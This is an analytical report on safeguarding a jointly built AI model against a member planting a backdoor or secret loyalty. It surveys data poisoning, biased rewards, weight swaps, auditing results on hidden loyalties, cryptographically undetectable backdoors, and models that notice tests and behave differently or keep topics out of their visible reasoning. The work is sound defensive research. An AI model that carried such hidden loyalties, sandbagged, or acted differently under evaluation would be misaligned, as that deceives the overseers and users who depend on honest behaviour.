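All these methods detect departures from the declared recipe, including a swap of the finished weights, but they do not show that the declared data were clean. If C supplies poisoned documents and the members include them in the agreed dataset, D can train honestly, every re-run will match, and the model will still have C's backdoor. A biased reward causes the same problem, since repeating the training reproduces the bias. Similarly, companies that implemented the Dual_EC standard perfectly also implemented its weakness.

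Verification therefore offers little direct protection against members at levels 1 and 3, but it means they can only hide poison in material that the others can examine. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the record also helps trace it to C, which may deter a member that wants to stay in the consortium.

### Trade secrets

To repeat a segment of training, a verifier needs the weights, the data and the code, which the members may want to keep from one another. Encrypting these in storage does not hide them from the verifier. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, points out that a verifier has to decrypt the weights to do the check. It suggests that the trust could do the check itself in secret or hire outsiders who are legally bound to silence. The verifier could also work on computers with no outside connection and be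 allowed to take away only a verdict.

Zero-knowledge proofs could let a supplier prove that it had followed the rules without showing its data to anyone, including competitors. Such a proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, describes a proof that a developer used only examples from a committed dataset and kept to agreed quotas, while the examples stay hidden.

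Such proofs take a great deal of computation for full training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs almost a second per update for a model with just 10 million weights. Many of these proofs also reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes. Peigné and colleagues' design would keep the method private and check only random samples of each calculation. They estimate that a working prototype is about three years away.

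Another kind of proof takes less computation but covers only a property of the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove, without revealing the model's weights, that the model achieves a stated loss on given text. The computation needed does not depend on how long the training took. Such a proof would show that D had delivered a competent model, but it would not reveal a planted objective, because a backdoored model can achieve the same loss as a clean one.

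Hiding the data also makes it harder to check for poisoned documents. Under Peigné and colleagues' design, D could prove that a public filter flags only a small share of a secret dataset. But because the filter is public, a defecting supplier could write poisoned documents that pass it. The members would do better to let at least one party that does not work for the supplier read the data, and to reserve proofs about secret material for the weights and the training method.

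## Would an independent evaluator find a planted objective?

An independent evaluator would sometimes find a planted objective. If D trained honestly on data that C had poisoned, every check on the training run will pass, and the members can find the objective only by examining the data or the finished model. In experiments, evaluators with the weights and the training data have found hidden objectives, while those who could only question the model have often failed. Even the best tools miss many planted behaviours, and cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors.

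An independent evaluator examines the finished model, and so could catch a defecting member at any of the first four access levels. This safeguard works only if that member cannot choose the evaluator, learn the tests beforehand or decide what the evaluator may see.

### What questioning can find

Researchers measure evaluators' skill with auditing games, in which one group plants an objective in a model and another tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly tried to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

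One team is a very small sample, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. But *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions another game from 2025 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tried the same with a secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They used versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help a particular politician, each model encouraged the user to act in about 70 per cent of conversations. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

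The auditors had five levels of knowledge, which the table labels K1 to K5 to distinguish them from the access levels. The last column gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

| | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Models can have hidden objectives | None |
| K2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | None |
| K3 | As K2, plus the situation in which this loyalty appears | None |
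| K4 | As K2, plus whom the model favours | 0 to 17%, depending on the method and the model |
| K5 | Everything above | 18% in one test |

The auditors tried five methods: asking the model directly, writing the first words of its answer, writing the first words of its private notes, giving it raw text to continue, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. They collected 30 answers per method from each model at each level. None of the 1,350 answers from the three model sizes at K1 to K3 revealed the loyalty. The best result at K4 came from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly, which revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 34 per cent.

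Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores could not reliably separate the loyal models from ordinary ones before K5. Even at K5, a loyal-looking answer was weak evidence of a planted loyalty, because the loyal models gave such answers in 40 to 50 per cent of Petri's conversations, while the smallest ordinary model did so in 70 per cent.

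These loyalties were narrow and the models were small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier model. Knowing whom the loyalty served helped the auditors a little, but knowing when it appeared did not help them at all.

### Swapping the names

A consortium's evaluator starts with something close to K4, because the members are the obvious suspects. To find out which member a model favours, if any, the evaluator can repeat the same test with different possible beneficiaries (matched controls). For example, it might describe a security flaw in C's software and ask whether C should tell its customers, then ask the same about A, B, D and E. If the model recommends silence only for C, the evaluator has reason to investigate whether the model favours C.

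This worked for Lamerton and Roger at K5. They replaced the politician the model favoured with four others. The model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for the others. In a larger set of prepared conversations, it wrongly supported another politician at most 1 per cent of the time.

The short list of suspects saves the evaluator a lot of work. Suppose the evaluator can think of 200 situations that might activate a loyalty and runs 20 conversations for each combination of situation and name. With five members, that takes 20,000 conversations. A company that had to consider 1,000 possible beneficiaries would need 4 million.

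The number of conversations needed also depends on how strong the favouritism is. An evaluator needs about 110 conversations per name to tell a rate of 18 per cent from one of 6 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the loyalty only raised the share of answers recommending C from 50 to 52 per cent, the evaluator would need about 9,800 per name. An automated auditor can run that many, but each extra name or situation tested adds another chance of a false alarm, so the evaluator should repeat any positive result with fresh questions before accusing a member.

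A model may also recommend C because C's product is better. The evaluator can control for this by stating identical facts about every company in the question. It can also run the test on a checkpoint from before C contributed anything and see whether the preference was already there.

Matched controls fail when the list lacks the right name, as it would if C were secretly working for a foreign government. They also fail if no test activates the loyalty, for example because it waits for a password the evaluator doesn't have. When Petri was given the politician's name but not the situation that activates the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger saw no meaningful difference between the names.

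### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the data than with the models. They gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and had it rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of the training data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
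| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They argue, fairly, that a single flagged example would be enough to start an investigation, but the samples are tiny. Five out of seven is compatible with a true rate of 36 to 92 per cent, and one out of three with 6 to 79 per cent. The figures also show only how many alarms were correct, not how many poisoned conversations the monitor caught. A random 100 conversations from the first set would contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of those 12.

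The poison was also very common in these sets. A random sample of 100 training documents would almost never include one of the 250 that were enough to plant a simple backdoor, so a consortium would have to run the monitor on every document. Even then, the monitor could miss disguised poison, as Andrew Draganov and colleagues showed in 2026.

### Looking inside the model

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested many white-box tools in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. Researchers built large collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Sawers, 2026, *Trojan force*). NIST ran a public leaderboard.

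The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the evaluator has similar clean models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

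Neither approach solves the problem for a jointly built language model. Reese and colleagues found that a method developed for images often failed on text, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. Those models accept a nearly unlimited range of inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Even after finding a backdoor, the teams had no sure way to remove it without harming the model.

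TrojAI also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. An image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and someone could exploit that much like a backdoor. So if an evaluator finds a trigger in a joint model, the suspected member can say it arose by accident. The provenance record would help settle this, because it shows whether any member supplied examples that teach the trigger.

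The teams in TrojAI mostly had to judge a finished model without its training data. This restriction was deliberate, because many organisations obtain models from elsewhere and never see how they were made. A consortium can give its evaluator much more information.

### How good are the tools against hidden preferences?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on behaviours closer to a secret loyalty. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

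The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as success.

| Tool added to ordinary questioning | Access to weights needed? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied raw texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | No | 53.2% |
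| Many varied openings for the model's own answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The white-box tools did worse than one might expect from Marks and colleagues' game. On average, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to audit, and lowered it slightly on those with the strongest training against confessing. In the hardest group, average success across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points.

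The two results are compatible. Marks and colleagues' successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the AI auditor did not have that data. The auditor also used its tools badly. It never tried a basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the investigations that offered one. The honesty tool often made models report faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on those. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools.

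Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped. But the auditor found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on two of the models by having the model write the user's part of many conversations, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. This is encouraging for a consortium, since a joint model that favoured C might similarly invent users from C.

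White-box tools did help with a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The auditor found this scepticism once in 16 tries by questioning alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's internal activity into recognisable topics, and 14 times with an activation oracle, a second model that describes such activity in words. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that, in medical models with planted biases, all three white-box methods helped auditors find racial bias, but one of them made age bias harder to find.

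A clean report from such an auditor should not reassure the members very much. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody has planted an objective, and the auditor finds planted objectives 35.5 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance is

0.05 × 0.645 / (0.05 × 0.645 + 0.95) ≈ 3.3 per cent

With the best tool in the table, it falls to about 2.2 per cent. An auditor that caught nine in ten would reduce it to 0.5 per cent. The table's detection rates come from behaviours that researchers planted by brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues say these may be easier to detect than behaviours instilled over the whole of training.

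An evaluator could use the checkpoints in a consortium's provenance record, which none of these auditors had. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It identified what the fine-tuning was about much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. With checkpoints from before and after C's reward came into use, an evaluator could look for what changed and check whether it matches what C said it was contributing.

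### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools will not find everything. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank tests the model thoroughly and does not find the backdoor.

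To call a backdoor undetectable, they require that every test T that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

|p₁ − p₀| ≈ 0

where p₁ is the probability that T raises the alarm on a backdoored model and p₀ is the probability that it does so on a clean one. The test may as well flip a coin.

They proved two results of this kind. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and to evaluators who can only send it inputs. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which nobody can forge without the secret key, so an evaluator without the key cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Someone who can read the model's internals might still notice what was added.

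The second result holds even if the evaluator has the weights and the training data. The builder follows the agreed training method on the agreed data but secretly chooses the random numbers that the method starts from. The proof covers only certain simple models, chiefly random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve. Neither proof shows that someone could hide a broad loyalty in a large language model from a white-box evaluator, but they do rule out any general guarantee that enough testing will find every backdoor.

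The members can block the attack in the second result by generating the random numbers together and verifying that D used them, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest. They leave open the harder problem of stopping a member that also designs the training method.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that a defector who only poisons data cannot get the same protection. If the model learned the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels on poisoned examples, an evaluator with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn that rule by repeating the procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

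The access levels therefore matter for detection too. A member at level 1 that relies on labels alone cannot use cryptography to hide its trigger, but a member at level 4 that sets the random numbers or edits the weights might. The proof is of limited practical help because the evaluator needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding the first one is usually the hard part. Kaneko's result also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has adjusted to fit a secret key.

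### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how one could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

One example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong. Suppose it works with the numbers 0 to 99 and starts again at 0 after 99, and a user wants to know 5 + 8. A defector may have corrupted exactly that sum, so instead of asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 5 + 30, which is 35, and for 8 − 30, which is 78 after wrapping around. The user then asks for 35 + 78, and the program answers 13. All three answers are right at least 55 per cent of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly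 correct.

The defector can corrupt any sum it chooses, but corrupting most random sums would make the program fail ordinary accuracy tests. The user doesn't need to know whether the program had a backdoor.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that versions of this method work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real models. It is hard to see how anyone could replace a request to a language model for legal advice with random questions whose answers combine into the same advice. For now, a consortium that suspects a member has to retrain the model without that member's contributions.

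### A model that suspects a test

A model can also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that it lets some models underperform on capability tests or appear safer than they are.

When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). The figure does not show how often the model behaved differently from how it would in real use. A model may mention the possibility of a test and carry on as usual, or it may suspect a test just as often in real use.

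Anthropic's own figures bear more directly on behaviour. In 43 per cent of its audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, an investigation of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

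Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less useful check. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes, as 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

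This matters a great deal for a broad loyalty but not for a simple backdoor. Matched controls do not solve the problem, because a model that detects signs of a test can treat all five members equally until the test is over.

The evaluator can make its tests more realistic, such as by replaying real users' requests with only the names changed. If it has the weights, it can also try to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access for this reason, and mentions that evaluators have already tested one Claude model while altering its internal activity. If the model favoured C only when the evaluator suppressed this suspicion, that would be strong evidence of a hidden objective.

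### What the evaluator needs to see

An evaluator with nothing but a chat window can do little more than ask questions and swap names. Each further kind of access makes other tests possible:

| Access | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Writing the start of an answer, or having the model write the user's part | Use the most successful tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' test |
| The weights | Examine internal activity, search for triggers and suppress awareness of a test |
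| Checkpoints from before and after each stage | See what changed when a member made its contribution |
| The training data and the provenance record | Look for poisoned examples and trace them to a supplier |
| The members' owners, major customers and governments | Draw up a fuller list of possible beneficiaries |

Many public AI services do not offer even the first of these. A consortium would have to promise all of them in its founding agreement, because a member with something to hide will find good commercial reasons to refuse later. C might say that its data is confidential, and that may well be true.

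The defector should know as little as possible about the tests. If it has a copy, it can keep adjusting its planted objective until the model passes. The evaluator can publish its general methods, but it should keep the questions secret and write new ones for every model.

### The members or an outsider?

Each member could evaluate the model separately. The four honest members have a strong motive to find a loyalty to the fifth, and a defector cannot capture all of them. If each had a 35.5 per cent chance of finding a planted objective and their results were independent, at least one would find it about 83 per cent of the time. In practice they would probably use similar tools and miss the same things, which would lower the figure.

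But separate evaluations require every member to have the weights and everyone else's data. They also make the defector one of the evaluators, so it can learn what the tools detect. A member could also falsely accuse a rival, so any member that reports a planted objective should have to share its questions and the model's answers to let others repeat the test.

An outside body can see confidential material from every member without passing it on, but it is also a single target. An evaluator that the consortium pays and can replace has a reason not to upset the most powerful member. A government institute would be a poor choice if its government belonged to the consortium or had a favourite among the companies. Like the Swiss intelligence service in the Crypto AG affair, it might benefit from keeping quiet about what it found. An evaluator that had to borrow D's engineers to run its tests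 would be as dependent on D as NIST was on NSA.

Members can reduce these risks by paying into a common fund, appointing the evaluator for a fixed term and requiring a large majority to dismiss it. They can also test the evaluator by sending it 20 models, ten of which have objectives planted by a trusted third party, without saying which ten. If it finds only three, a clean report from it is weak evidence that a model has no planted objective. The test doesn't measure honesty, since a captured evaluator could find all ten and still not report a real one. To guard against that, the members could hire a second evaluator from another country, or have E repeat a random sample of the tests.

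Governments and companies made some promises about outside checks in 2026 but left most of the details open. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies, including NVIDIA, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to form internal safety teams. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company follows its own procedures without testing a model for a hidden loyalty. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France, five other countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines.

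Each of these promises also concerns a single company. NVIDIA's auditor will work for NVIDIA, so the other members of its coalition would need their own agreement that lets them choose an evaluator for the joint model and see its findings.

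## What would a consortium that combined these safeguards look like, and what would still get through?

A consortium that combined all five safeguards could make it very hard for one member to seize the model, wreck it or swap its weights. Well-disguised training data and slightly biased rewards would still sometimes get through. A conspiracy might too, if the right members joined it or the members shared a compromised tool.

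### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete published design is the philosopher William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill tentatively favours such a project and expects many of his details to be wrong.

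Nine countries would found the consortium: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The US would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and outside countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares.

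Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include the model's alignment targets (the basic goals and values in its specification), its deployment and the release of its weights.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix has only the first condition. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of shares would carry votes. The US would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could change the model's goals without any other country's consent. This assumes that non-voting shares are left out of the count, which the draft does not settle. Also requiring six founders to agree would prevent the US from making such a change alone.

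The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Half of its computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that six founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

The voting scheme comes from Intelsat, through which the US and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country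 had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days of deadlock, so Europe could delay them but not block them permanently.

Intelsat's members could see what they were voting on, and each could tell whether its telephone calls got through. Members of an AI consortium could not be as sure of their model, because it can pass every test they set and still have a secret loyalty.

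MacAskill's plan is strongest against open seizure. He proposes the kill switches and the encryption in case the US defects, for example by taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. The other founders could then switch the machines off, and the US could not decrypt stored weights by itself. It might still copy any weights that were in memory at the time.

The plan does much less against covert changes. The draft treaty mentions constraints that should keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, but it has no method for checking this. The hired developer would write the code and the rewards, which would give it at least level 3 access, and whoever ran the American data centres would have level 4. Either could plant a hidden objective without breaking a voting rule, and six founders might then decrypt and release the model without knowing about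 it.

A kill switch can also help a defector, because a founder that can use it alone can threaten to stop the project whenever it loses a vote. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) mentions a version in which a set number of parties must agree before anyone can disable the hardware remotely.

### Checks inside a single national project

Two reports on centralised projects focus more on what happens inside the organisation. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry mainly about disloyal leaders. They want auditors to see the weights and training data, along with the training code, the code that generated the data and the full edit history. Planting a loyalty in a model may require very specific techniques, which would be much easier to spot in the code and edit history. They also want a test team to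 try to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions, to check whether the project's defences work together. A centralised project should also answer to legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project under the direct control of the US government. It focuses on loss of control and misuse and mostly sets aside concentration of power, though it lists a power grab by insiders among the crises to plan for. A board of technical experts would have to approve progress by a supermajority at four kinds of checkpoint: before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and before each expansion of access. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people.

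Her plan conflicts with MacAskill's over emergency shutdown. She wants to cut the data centre off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. Even the president would have to act through a designated person on site. In a consortium, that person would probably work for the host. The other members would need their own staff in the building, or the host could ignore an order to stop.

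### A design for five members

Suppose five members, A to E, build a model and divide the work so that nobody checks their own contribution. A drafts the specification and handles the release, B writes the training code and supplies data, C writes the reward and filters data, D hosts and runs the machines, and E evaluates the model. They also appoint an outside evaluator, F, for a fixed term.

1. **Before training**, all five sign the specification. It treats favouritism towards any company, state or person as a breach unless the members have approved it. Later changes need all five signatures too.
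2. **While they prepare the data, code and rewards**, the members record who supplied each item. C filters B's data and E checks a sample of what C let through. Two members who neither wrote a piece of code or a reward nor will run it must approve it.
3. **During training**, D works from data, code and settings whose hashes it has already published, and from random numbers that all five members generated together. A and E each repeat randomly chosen segments with different tools.
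4. **After the last change to the weights**, E and F test the model separately. Both have the weights, the data and the saved checkpoints.
5. **At release**, four of the five members sign the hash of the tested weights and system prompt.

The members need five signatures to change the specification but only four to release the model, because a veto over the release would let one defector hold up the whole project. If one member refuses a change to the specification, the old text stays in force and work continues.

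Robust aggregation plays only a small part here, because D trains the model in one place and there are no separate updates to compare. The members could use it for data they refuse to hand over. Each would fine-tune a copy of the model on its own machines and send an update, and all five would repeat the calculation that combines the updates.

The design also makes conspiracy harder. With only the basic division of work, six of the ten possible pairs of members could complete a harmful change. F's tests guard against the three of these pairs that include E. The four signatures stop A and D from swapping the weights and releasing them. Outside approval of the code guards against B and D, and E's check of the filtered data guards against B and C. Each of these pairs is now supposed to need a third party's help, but a pair or even a lone member may still succeed without help because an honest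 checker can miss something.

### Contaminated data

If B slips a few hundred poisoned documents into its data, E's sample will almost certainly contain none of them, so C's filter is the first real chance to catch them. If the filter misses them, D trains honestly on the agreed data and every repeated training segment matches. The next chance comes when E and F examine the finished model and the data. The poisoning is therefore caught only if C, E or F recognises the poison or its effect, and existing tools often fail at both.

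The record of who supplied each document is still valuable. In its note on data poisoning research, Forethought describes three measures: preventing anyone from swapping the deployed model, auditing the finished model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all the training data. It expects defenders with all three to have a strong advantage, but without the record, it expects the other two to eventually be insufficient against the most dangerous attacks. The record lets C, E and F search the data again whenever better tools appear, including after release.

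E and F also benefit from testing last, because a defector cannot adjust its poison in response to the tests once the members can no longer change the weights.

### An altered reward or specification

C could write a reward that gives slightly higher scores to answers that favour C. Two other members read it first, but if the preference looks like a fair judgement of quality, both may approve. Repeating the training only reproduces the bias. (It would expose D if D ran a different reward from the approved one.)

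The main safeguard is therefore evaluation. E and F can compare checkpoints from before and after the reward came into use, and ask the model the same questions with the members' names swapped. This works only if the specification is clear enough to make the preference a breach and the preference is strong enough to measure. A model that favours C only when the options are nearly equal could pass.

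A could try something similar through the specification, for example by proposing that the model prefer "established" suppliers in a market where A is the only one. The other four have to sign and have their own interests to protect, but they may not foresee how the clause would work in practice. E can help by writing test questions from every clause before anyone signs. If the questions about established suppliers all have the same answer, A's competitors will notice.

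### Swapped final weights

D could wait until the tests are over, fine-tune a copy of the model to favour D, and deploy that copy. If the weights are public, the signatures should reveal the change, because the altered file has a different hash from the one that four members signed.

The safeguard is weaker if users reach the model only through D's servers, because D could report the correct hash while running something else. The members would have to run the service elsewhere, check the answers, or rely on hardware that D cannot control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would encrypt weights before the weights leave the device, possibly so that only particular other devices could decrypt them. The devices could also refuse to run a model without the agreed safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted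 work could produce a convincing prototype, but Peigné and colleagues expected new verification chips to take much longer.

The signatures would not prevent D from keeping a private copy and altering it for its own use. Other people's copies would be unaffected, but D would have a powerful model that no longer followed the agreed rules. If the members intend to publish the weights, this hardly matters, because anyone could then do the same.

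### A tool that all the checks share

The members could defeat their own safeguards by using the same AI model to filter data, review code and test the result, because one hidden flaw in that model would affect every check. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens what another model reads and writes. The classifier lost so little robustness that testers might not have noticed. The agenda recommends that evaluation tools come from a different source than the systems they evaluate, so F should not use a tool that any of the five built.

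Some planted objectives will probably survive these safeguards, so the members also need protection after release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which means using a model on the assumption that it may be compromised. Operators restrict the model to narrow tasks, isolate it from important systems and have people or other models monitor what it does. This could stop a coding agent loyal to C from reaching a bank's servers, but it would do less to prevent advice that slightly favours C.

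### The five safeguards at the five access levels

In this table, "stops" means that a lone defector should nearly always fail if the safeguard works as intended. "Limits" means that the safeguard reduces the harm or raises the chance of discovery.

| | 1. Supplies data | 2. Computes updates | 3. Runs one stage | 4. Operates machines or holds weights | 5. Has an accomplice or a captured checker |
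|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | Limits | Stops sabotage, limits the rest | Does not help | Does not help | Limits |
| Separation of duties | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not help |
| Two-person rule | Limits | Does not help | Limits | Stops swaps, limits the rest | Limits |
| Verification of training | Does not help | Limits | Does not help | Stops swaps, limits the rest | Limits |
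| Independent evaluation | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Robust aggregation stops a saboteur at level 2 only if most members are honest and have similar data, and a saboteur can hide a planted objective in updates that look ordinary. At level 1, it helps if the tainted data affects only a minority of the updates. It has no effect on rewards, or on changes that the operator makes afterwards. In a larger group, honest members may still outvote two colluders, but anyone who has captured the aggregator can ignore robust aggregation altogether.

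Up to level 4, separation of duties gives an honest member a chance to see each contribution. That member may overlook the problem, so the entries are marked "limits". At level 5, the defector can choose the member who checks its work as its accomplice. Basic separation then fails, so the five-member design needed additions.

A second approver can read a dataset or a reward but learns almost nothing from the numbers in an update. Signatures stop a swap at level 4 because the approver only has to compare hashes. They also help at level 5 if a release requires more signatures than there are conspirators. For example, if four signatures are required, three dishonest members could not release a model by themselves.

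Verification repeats training with the same data and rewards, so it doesn't prevent attacks that use poisoned data or biased rewards (levels 1 and 3), though it helps trace who was responsible later. At level 2, another member can repeat some of the updates if it is allowed to see the data. At level 4, verification exposes a swap but may miss one altered segment among a thousand. An accomplice cannot easily protect the operator, because any honest member with the data and code can repeat a segment to check it.

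Independent evaluation is the only safeguard with the same entry throughout. The evaluator examines the result, so it matters less who caused the problem or how many people helped. Evaluation never reliably stops a defector, because its tools miss too much, and it doesn't help if the evaluator has been captured.

### Delay and trade secrets

Critics could object that a careful consortium will lose to a careless rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when countries do not cooperate, each has a rational motive to give up verification to preserve its relative capability.

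Liu and Sharma's checking software would cause a modest delay. It slowed their tests by at most 19 per cent, which would add about 17 days to a three-month run, although they tested only small models. Waiting for approvals may take longer, and the members could set deadlines for reviewers. They should also get their information about rivals from people who gain nothing from haste. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to separate the staff who track foreign projects from those who build the model, since builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

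Under Forethought's proposal, the founders would instead pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen without the project, and would stop training frontier models outside it. MacAskill hopes this would put them far enough ahead to slow down at crucial points. This works only for a consortium that is ahead, and EFAI, with a starting budget of a little over €1 billion, is unlikely to be. For a smaller project, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has a more useful suggestion, that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. Safety checks would then help a consortium sell its model.

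Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, but competing AI companies are unlikely to accept that. If a company refuses outsiders full access, *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that its own staff do the deeper audit and outsiders do a limited one. This fallback is weak in a consortium because the internal staff work for the suspect. F needs full access, under a legal duty of confidentiality and on computers that it cannot copy from.

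Hardware can at least protect the members' secrets from the host. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth among the field's needs. This technique keeps weights, code and data inside a protected part of the chip while the machine uses them, so D could run the training without reading B's data. The members would still have to let F see whatever they hid from D.

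### False accusations

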